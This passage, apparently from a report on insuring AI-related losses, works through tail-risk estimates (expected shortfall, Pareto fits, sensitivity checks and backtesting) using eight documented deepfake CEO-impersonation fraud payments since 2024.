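Cyber insurance already uses several of these limits, according to Gen Re. Lloyd's of London requires standalone cyber policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks. The industry's model wording allows insurers to set a separate limit for all losses from a "widespread event", defined as one that affects a stated number of external computer systems (the suggested figure is five). In most cyber reinsurance, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses, and many of these contracts cap its payments at around 300% of the premiums it receives.

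These clauses apply to cyber losses in general, including those that involve AI. The AI exclusions that more than 60 insurers filed for in 2026 go further, because insurers pay nothing for a fully excluded loss. Such a loss may also never appear in claims data, which would make severity harder to estimate in the future.

A capped loss is recorded, but often only at the capped amount. Albrecher and Beirlant note that a reinsurer may never learn the full size of a claim that exceeds its limit. Suppose each loss on the invented list of twenty had a policy limit of $50,000. The $60,000 and $120,000 losses would both appear as $50,000, and the empirical ES at 10% would fall from $90,000 to $50,000. Fitting a Pareto law to the capped amounts as if they were the full losses gives an ES of $101,000, down from $132,000 with the full list.

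An analyst can correct for the caps by treating each capped amount as a minimum. For the Pareto law, the estimated tail index is then the number of uncapped losses divided by the sum of the logarithms of all twenty recorded amounts, with each amount measured in units of the smallest loss. That gives an index of 18/12.07, or 1.49, and an ES of $142,000. The analyst can make this correction only by knowing which claims reached their limit, so insurers that share claims data should mark those claims.

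## An estimate worked through and checked on real AI incidents

Frauds that use a cloned voice or face are among the few AI incidents for which companies, police or prosecutors often give an exact sum. This example covers only cases in which an employee paid out company money because fraudsters used AI to imitate the voice or face of a senior colleague. Eight such payments since January 2024 are documented well enough to use, which is enough for a worked example but too few for a precise answer.

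### Eight documented payments

The largest loss was at Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm. An employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). The South China Morning Post gives this as US$25.6 million. Police received a report of the fraud on January 29, 2024, but did not name the company (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

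Six more losses come from an indictment that a federal court in Manhattan unsealed in November 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists them to the dollar. Prosecutors allege that three men and their associates took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes the alleged method. An employee with authority to make large payments received a message from someone posing as the CEO about a confidential deal, then a call in an AI-generated voice, sometimes with a generated face. An impostor posing as a lawyer for the deal then told the employee how to make the transfer. The defendants are presumed innocent (Brinsa, 2026, *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*). The amounts could be right even if a court acquits them, because the companies may have lost the money to someone else.

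The eighth case comes from the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). In March 2025, the finance director of a multinational company joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of its chief executive and then paid just over $499,000.

| Victim | Date | Amount paid | Amount in 2025 dollars | Who gave the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, Hong Kong office | January 2024 | $25,600,000 | $26.4 million | Arup and police |
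| Financial technology company, UK | July 2024 to February 2026 | $11,578,474 | $11.6 million | US indictment |
| Pet food company, Florida | July 2024 to February 2026 | $5,242,747 | $5.2 million | US indictment |
| Hospital system, Missouri | July 2024 to February 2026 | $4,829,580 | $4.8 million | US indictment |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | July 2024 to February 2026 | $4,639,918 | $4.6 million | US indictment |
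| Hospital system, California | July 2024 to February 2026 | $2,968,497 | $3.0 million | US indictment |
| Bank, Rhode Island | July 2024 to February 2026 | $2,684,580 | $2.7 million | US indictment |
| Multinational company, Singapore | March 2025 | $499,000 | $0.5 million | Singapore police |

The six losses have no individual dates, so the common year is 2025, the middle of the period in the indictment. Only the Arup loss needs adjusting, by about 3% for a year of US inflation. If one of the six happened a year earlier or later, its adjusted amount would be wrong by a similar percentage, which is negligible here.

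The amounts are what each company paid, before any recovery. In the Singapore case, police in Hong Kong and Singapore withheld or seized the full amount within two days of the payment, so the company's final loss may be close to zero. This does not affect the estimates below, because even the full amount is too small to be in the tail.

Attempted frauds belong on a separate list. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorized a transfer of $2.85 million, according to Edelson, but the firm's operations department stopped it. In the Singapore case, the fraudsters' request for another $1.4 million made the finance director suspicious.

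### The average of the worst fifth

The worst fifth of eight losses is 1.6 losses, so the empirical ES at p = 20% is

($26.4 million + 0.6 × $11.6 million)/1.6 = $20.8 million.

The average of all eight losses is $7.4 million. A smaller p would be hard to justify, because at p = 10% the ES would equal the Arup loss.

### A Pareto tail and its interval

To allow for losses larger than Arup's, we can fit a Pareto tail above a threshold of $2.5 million, which seven of the eight losses exceed. If we divide each of these seven losses by $2.5 million and take the logarithm of each result, the logarithms add up to 6.15. The estimated tail index is therefore a = 7/6.15, or 1.14.

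By a standard result, if the Pareto law holds and the losses are independent, 2 × a × 6.15 follows a chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom, two for each loss. 90% of that distribution lies between 6.57 and 23.68. Dividing these limits by 12.3 gives a 90% interval for a of 0.53 to 1.93. The interval includes values below 1, for which the average loss would be infinite.

The fitted tail gives a VaR at 20% of $9.1 million and an ES of $75 million, but the ES includes some frauds far larger than any company could pay for, so losses need a cap. Arup's money left in 15 transfers averaging $1.7 million, so the limit on a single payment matters less than how much staff can send before somebody notices. A cap of $100 million is generous for most companies, and $1 billion would suit only the largest banks and corporations. Neither cap changes the fitted tail index.

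| Tail index a | ES (20%), limit of $100 million | ES (20%), limit of $1 billion | ES (20%), no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 (upper end of the interval) | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| 1.14 (best fit) | $28 million | $41 million | $75 million |
| 0.53 (lower end of the interval) | $85 million | $337 million | Infinite |

With the best-fitting index, switching between the two limits changes the estimate by about half. Varying the index across its interval changes the estimate eightfold with the lower limit and thirtyfold with the higher one. More evidence about how heavy the tail is would therefore improve the estimate more than a better argument about the limit.

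The results also depend on the threshold. At $2 million, the same seven losses are in the tail, but the index falls to 0.91 and the two limited estimates rise to $36 million and $68 million. Starting the curve at the smallest loss, $499,000, would give an index of only 0.46, mainly because the list contains no losses between $499,000 and $2.7 million. Frauds of that size surely happen, so the gap probably comes from what gets published, and it would be misleading to fit a curve as if the gap were real.

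### Borderline cases

Some frauds that narrowly fail the definition are large enough to matter. Lo reports in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used* that a merchant in Hong Kong lost HK$145 million (about $18.6 million) after hearing the cloned voice of a supplier's finance manager. This case fails the definition because the voice belonged to someone outside the buyer's business, and the merchant was buying equipment, not following a superior's instructions.

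South China Morning Post's *How a victim lost US$3.8 million in Singapore deepfake Zoom scam* describes a fraud that used deepfakes of government officials, including Singapore's prime minister. The OECD's *Singapore Businessman Scammed via Deepfake Impersonation of Government Officials* (2026) identifies the victim as a businessman. The Standard reports that another businessman lost over HK$10 million (about $1.3 million) to a scam that used a cloned voice of his father.

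Adding all three gives eleven losses and raises the empirical ES from $20.8 million to $21.5 million. The fitted estimates rise from $28 million to about $31 million and from $41 million to about $49 million. Adding the stopped transfer of $2.85 million to the original eight instead would lower the empirical ES to $19.8 million. The definition of the class is therefore a minor source of error here.

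Older cases could have a larger effect. The list starts in 2024, but fraudsters were already using cloned voices against companies before then. Adding one earlier loss of $35 million would raise the empirical ES to $31 million.

### Frauds that nobody has itemized

The six losses in the indictment add up to $31.9 million, about a quarter of the alleged total. The other $97 million came from companies whose individual losses are not public, and the estimate depends heavily on how large each of those losses was.

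Suppose prosecutors listed the six largest losses. No other victim would then have lost more than $2.7 million, so there must be at least 37 others. If there are exactly 37, with an average loss of $2.6 million, the full list has 45 losses and its worst fifth is the nine largest. The ES falls from $20.8 million to $7.1 million. If the list instead left out two companies that lost $48.5 million each, they would also account for the missing money, and the ES would rise to $48.5 million.

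The first possibility seems more likely. Brinsa writes that the network allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and an indictment is more likely to name large losses than small ones. Smaller frauds by other groups are also less likely to reach the news. The only documented loss below $2.5 million became public because the police wanted to announce that they had recovered the money. Leaving out unreported cases therefore probably makes the estimates too high for such frauds overall.

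Some large losses do stay hidden, however. Arup's name became public almost four months after the police received the report. The six losses in the indictment were missing from the table for between nine months and more than two years, and news reports still identify the companies only by industry and location. Greig (2026), in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI*, reports that the FBI has asked other possible victims to come forward. If even one company does, its loss could raise the estimate by more than all the small cases lower it.

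### One alleged network behind six losses

Six of the eight losses allegedly come from one group using one script. The Singapore case looks much the same. The finance director received a message from a supposed executive, signed a nondisclosure agreement and spoke to a fake partner at a law firm. No public evidence connects the case to the defendants, and another group may have copied a method that works.

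Fraudsters who share a script can cause similar losses, because they target companies of a certain size and request sums that an employee can send without further approval. The six losses in the indictment all lie between $2.7 million and $11.6 million. If their logarithms have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the seven losses in the tail carry about as much information as three independent ones, and the 90% interval for the tail index widens from 0.53–1.93 to roughly 0.3–2.4.

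Dependence also tends to make the empirical ES too low. Unreported small cases make it too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

For an insurer that had covered all the victims, the loss from this network would be the whole $129 million, nearly five times the largest loss in the table.

### Removing the largest loss

Without Arup, the worst fifth of the remaining seven losses is 1.4 losses, and every estimate falls by about half or more.

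| | All eight losses | Without Arup |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical ES (20%) | $20.8 million | $9.8 million |
| Fitted tail index | 1.14 | 1.58 |
| Fitted ES, limit of $100 million | $28 million | $15 million |
| Fitted ES, limit of $1 billion | $41 million | $16 million |

Removing any other loss instead leaves the empirical ES between $20.3 million and $22.1 million. The fitted estimates depend on the Arup loss nearly as much as the empirical one does, even though the curve uses all seven losses in the tail, because Arup makes up 38% of the sum of logarithms used to calculate the index.

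### The estimate in earlier years

Another check is to recompute the estimate from what was public at the end of each year.

| Date | Documented losses | Empirical ES (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | None | No estimate |
| End of 2024 | 1 | $26.4 million |
| End of 2025 | 2 | $26.4 million |
| November 2026 | 8 | $20.8 million |

With heavy-tailed losses, the estimate usually drifts down during quiet periods and jumps when a new record loss occurs. Here the largest loss came first, so an analyst using this definition had no losses to work with before it, and afterwards the estimate could only stay the same or fall.

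The losses came in this order by chance. If the other seven had come first, the estimate just before the Arup fraud would have been $9.8 million, and the fraud would have cost 2.7 times that. The next loss could also far exceed today's estimate. If the frauds are independent draws from one distribution, there is a one-in-nine chance that the next one will be larger than all eight so far. A loss of $50 million would raise the empirical ES from $20.8 million to $39.5 million.

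Dating the losses by when they happened, rather than when they became public, would be a better test. That isn't possible yet because the indictment doesn't list a date for each victim.

### How often lists of eight give too low an estimate

A third check assumes the fitted curve is correct and tests how the same procedure would perform on other lists of eight losses drawn from it. An analyst would normally simulate several thousand lists, but this curve is simple enough to calculate the results directly, as in the table below. The calculations for the fitted estimates assume that every list has seven losses above the threshold, as the real one does.

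| | Limit of $100 million | Limit of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| True ES (20%) of the curve | $28 million | $41 million |
| Empirical estimate too low | 70% of lists | 81% of lists |
| Empirical estimate less than half the truth | 42% of lists | 59% of lists |
| Fitted estimate too low | 55% of lists | 55% of lists |
| Fitted estimate less than half the truth | 21% of lists | 31% of lists |

The fitted estimate is clearly better, but even with the right family of curves, threshold and limit, it comes out at less than half the true ES on at least one list in five. For the real list, the right choices are unknown and the losses are probably not independent, so these percentages are best read as minimum failure rates.

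Under the fitted curve, the next fraud has about an 8% chance of costing more than a reserve of $20.8 million and about a 4% chance of costing more than one of $41 million.

### Why backtesting is of little use

Banks check their risk estimates by backtesting, which means comparing each estimate with the loss that followed. Pitera and Schmidt describe the standard regulatory version, in which a bank counts the days in a 250-day trading year when its loss exceeded its estimated VaR. If a 1% VaR estimate is accurate, this happens on 2.5 days a year on average. Fewer than five such days put the estimate in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone, and ten or more in a red zone.

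Even if every fraud on the list had a date, an estimate based on the first four would leave only four losses to test it on. At p = 20%, an average of 0.8 of those four losses should exceed an accurate VaR. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the analyst could reject the estimate only if at least three of the four exceeded it. If the VaR were so low that losses exceeded it 40% of the time, twice as often as intended, the test would detect this in only 18% of cases.

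ES is harder to backtest than VaR because the test has to consider how large the excess losses are as well as how many there are. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, work out how many observations one recent method needs. Wang, Wang and Ziegel introduced the method in 2026, and it works like a series of bets against the forecaster. For each new loss X, with a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast r, the tester computes

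e = max(X − v, 0)/(p × (r − v)).

If both forecasts are right, e averages exactly 1, because the excess over the VaR, counted as zero for losses below the VaR, averages p × (ES − VaR). If the VaR forecast is right but the ES forecast is too low, e averages more than 1.

The tester starts with a capital of 1 and stakes a share s of it on each loss, which multiplies the capital by 1 − s + s × e. If a loss is below the VaR, e is 0 and the tester loses the stake. When the ES forecast is high enough, the capital is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee holds however long the test runs, so the tester can check after every loss and stop at any time.

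A threshold of 20 is very cautious in practice. Oestmann and Dickhaus recommend 3.5 for a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In their simulations with correct forecasts, the capital passed 3.5 within 1,000 observations in 2.9% to 3.7% of runs. They then made the forecasts too low and recorded how many observations the test needed to detect the error in 80% of runs.

| True distribution | Tail probability p | VaR and ES both forecast at half their true value | VaR and ES both forecast at 80% of their true value | VaR correct, gap between VaR and ES halved |
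|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 33 | 197 | 722 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 5% | 50 | 491 | 867 |
| Normal | 1% | 46 | 384 | 3,670 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 1% | 100 | 1,371 | 4,406 |
| Generalized Pareto above the 5% VaR, ξ = 0.2 | 1% | 751 | More than 6,000 | 4,754 |

An error in the tail's shape is also hard to detect. In one simulation, the true excesses had shape ξ = 0.2, but the forecaster assumed ξ = 0, with the right scale. The test needed 3,563 observations to detect the error at p = 1%.

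The last column of the table matters most for AI incidents, because a short list of losses leaves more doubt about the ES than about the VaR. Only losses above the VaR provide evidence that the ES is too low, and if the VaR is correct, a share p of all losses exceed it. Multiplying each number in the column by its p gives between 36 and 48 losses above the VaR, a fairly narrow range for five quite different cases.

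If the same held at p = 20%, a test of the fraud estimate would need 180 to 240 new losses. Eight losses were documented in 34 months, which is fewer than three a year, so at that rate the test would take about 65 to 85 years. It would probably need even more losses, because Oestmann and Dickhaus found that heavier tails generally needed more observations. The estimated ξ for the frauds is 0.88, while none of the simulated distributions has a ξ above 0.2.

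A long test would also assume that the frauds stay the same. When Oestmann and Dickhaus made the variance rise and fall over time, so that the forecasts were too low only in some periods, the standard test detected the problem in 36% of runs of 1,000 observations. A version that sets its bets from the latest 50 observations detected it in 65%, but no list of AI frauds has that many cases.

For now, two better checks are to recompute the estimate with some losses left out and to recompute it from lists of losses drawn from the fitted curve. These checks can show that an estimate is fragile but can't confirm that it is correct.

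### How to state the result

A single figure such as $28 million would leave out most of what the checks showed. A statement for an insurer or a company's board could read as follows.

Eight payments are on record since January 2024 in which company staff were defrauded by a cloned voice or face, and the worst fifth cost $21 million each on average, in 2025 dollars. Allowing for losses larger than any on record raises the estimate to $28 million if no fraud can cost more than $100 million, and to $41 million if the limit is $1 billion. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be as low as $11 million or as high as $340 million. Six of the eight payments are allegations in one US indictment, and without the largest payment the $21 million average would be $10 million. The two higher estimates assume that losses above $2.5 million follow a Pareto law. The range also assumes that the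 losses are independent, which is doubtful because one group may be responsible for most of them. Smaller frauds are probably missing from the record, which would make the estimates too high, but one large unreported fraud could make them much too low. The figures cover money paid out, before any recovery, and exclude attempted frauds, frauds on private individuals, and indirect costs such as legal fees. They don't measure how often these frauds happen, and they may not apply to future frauds that use better tools.
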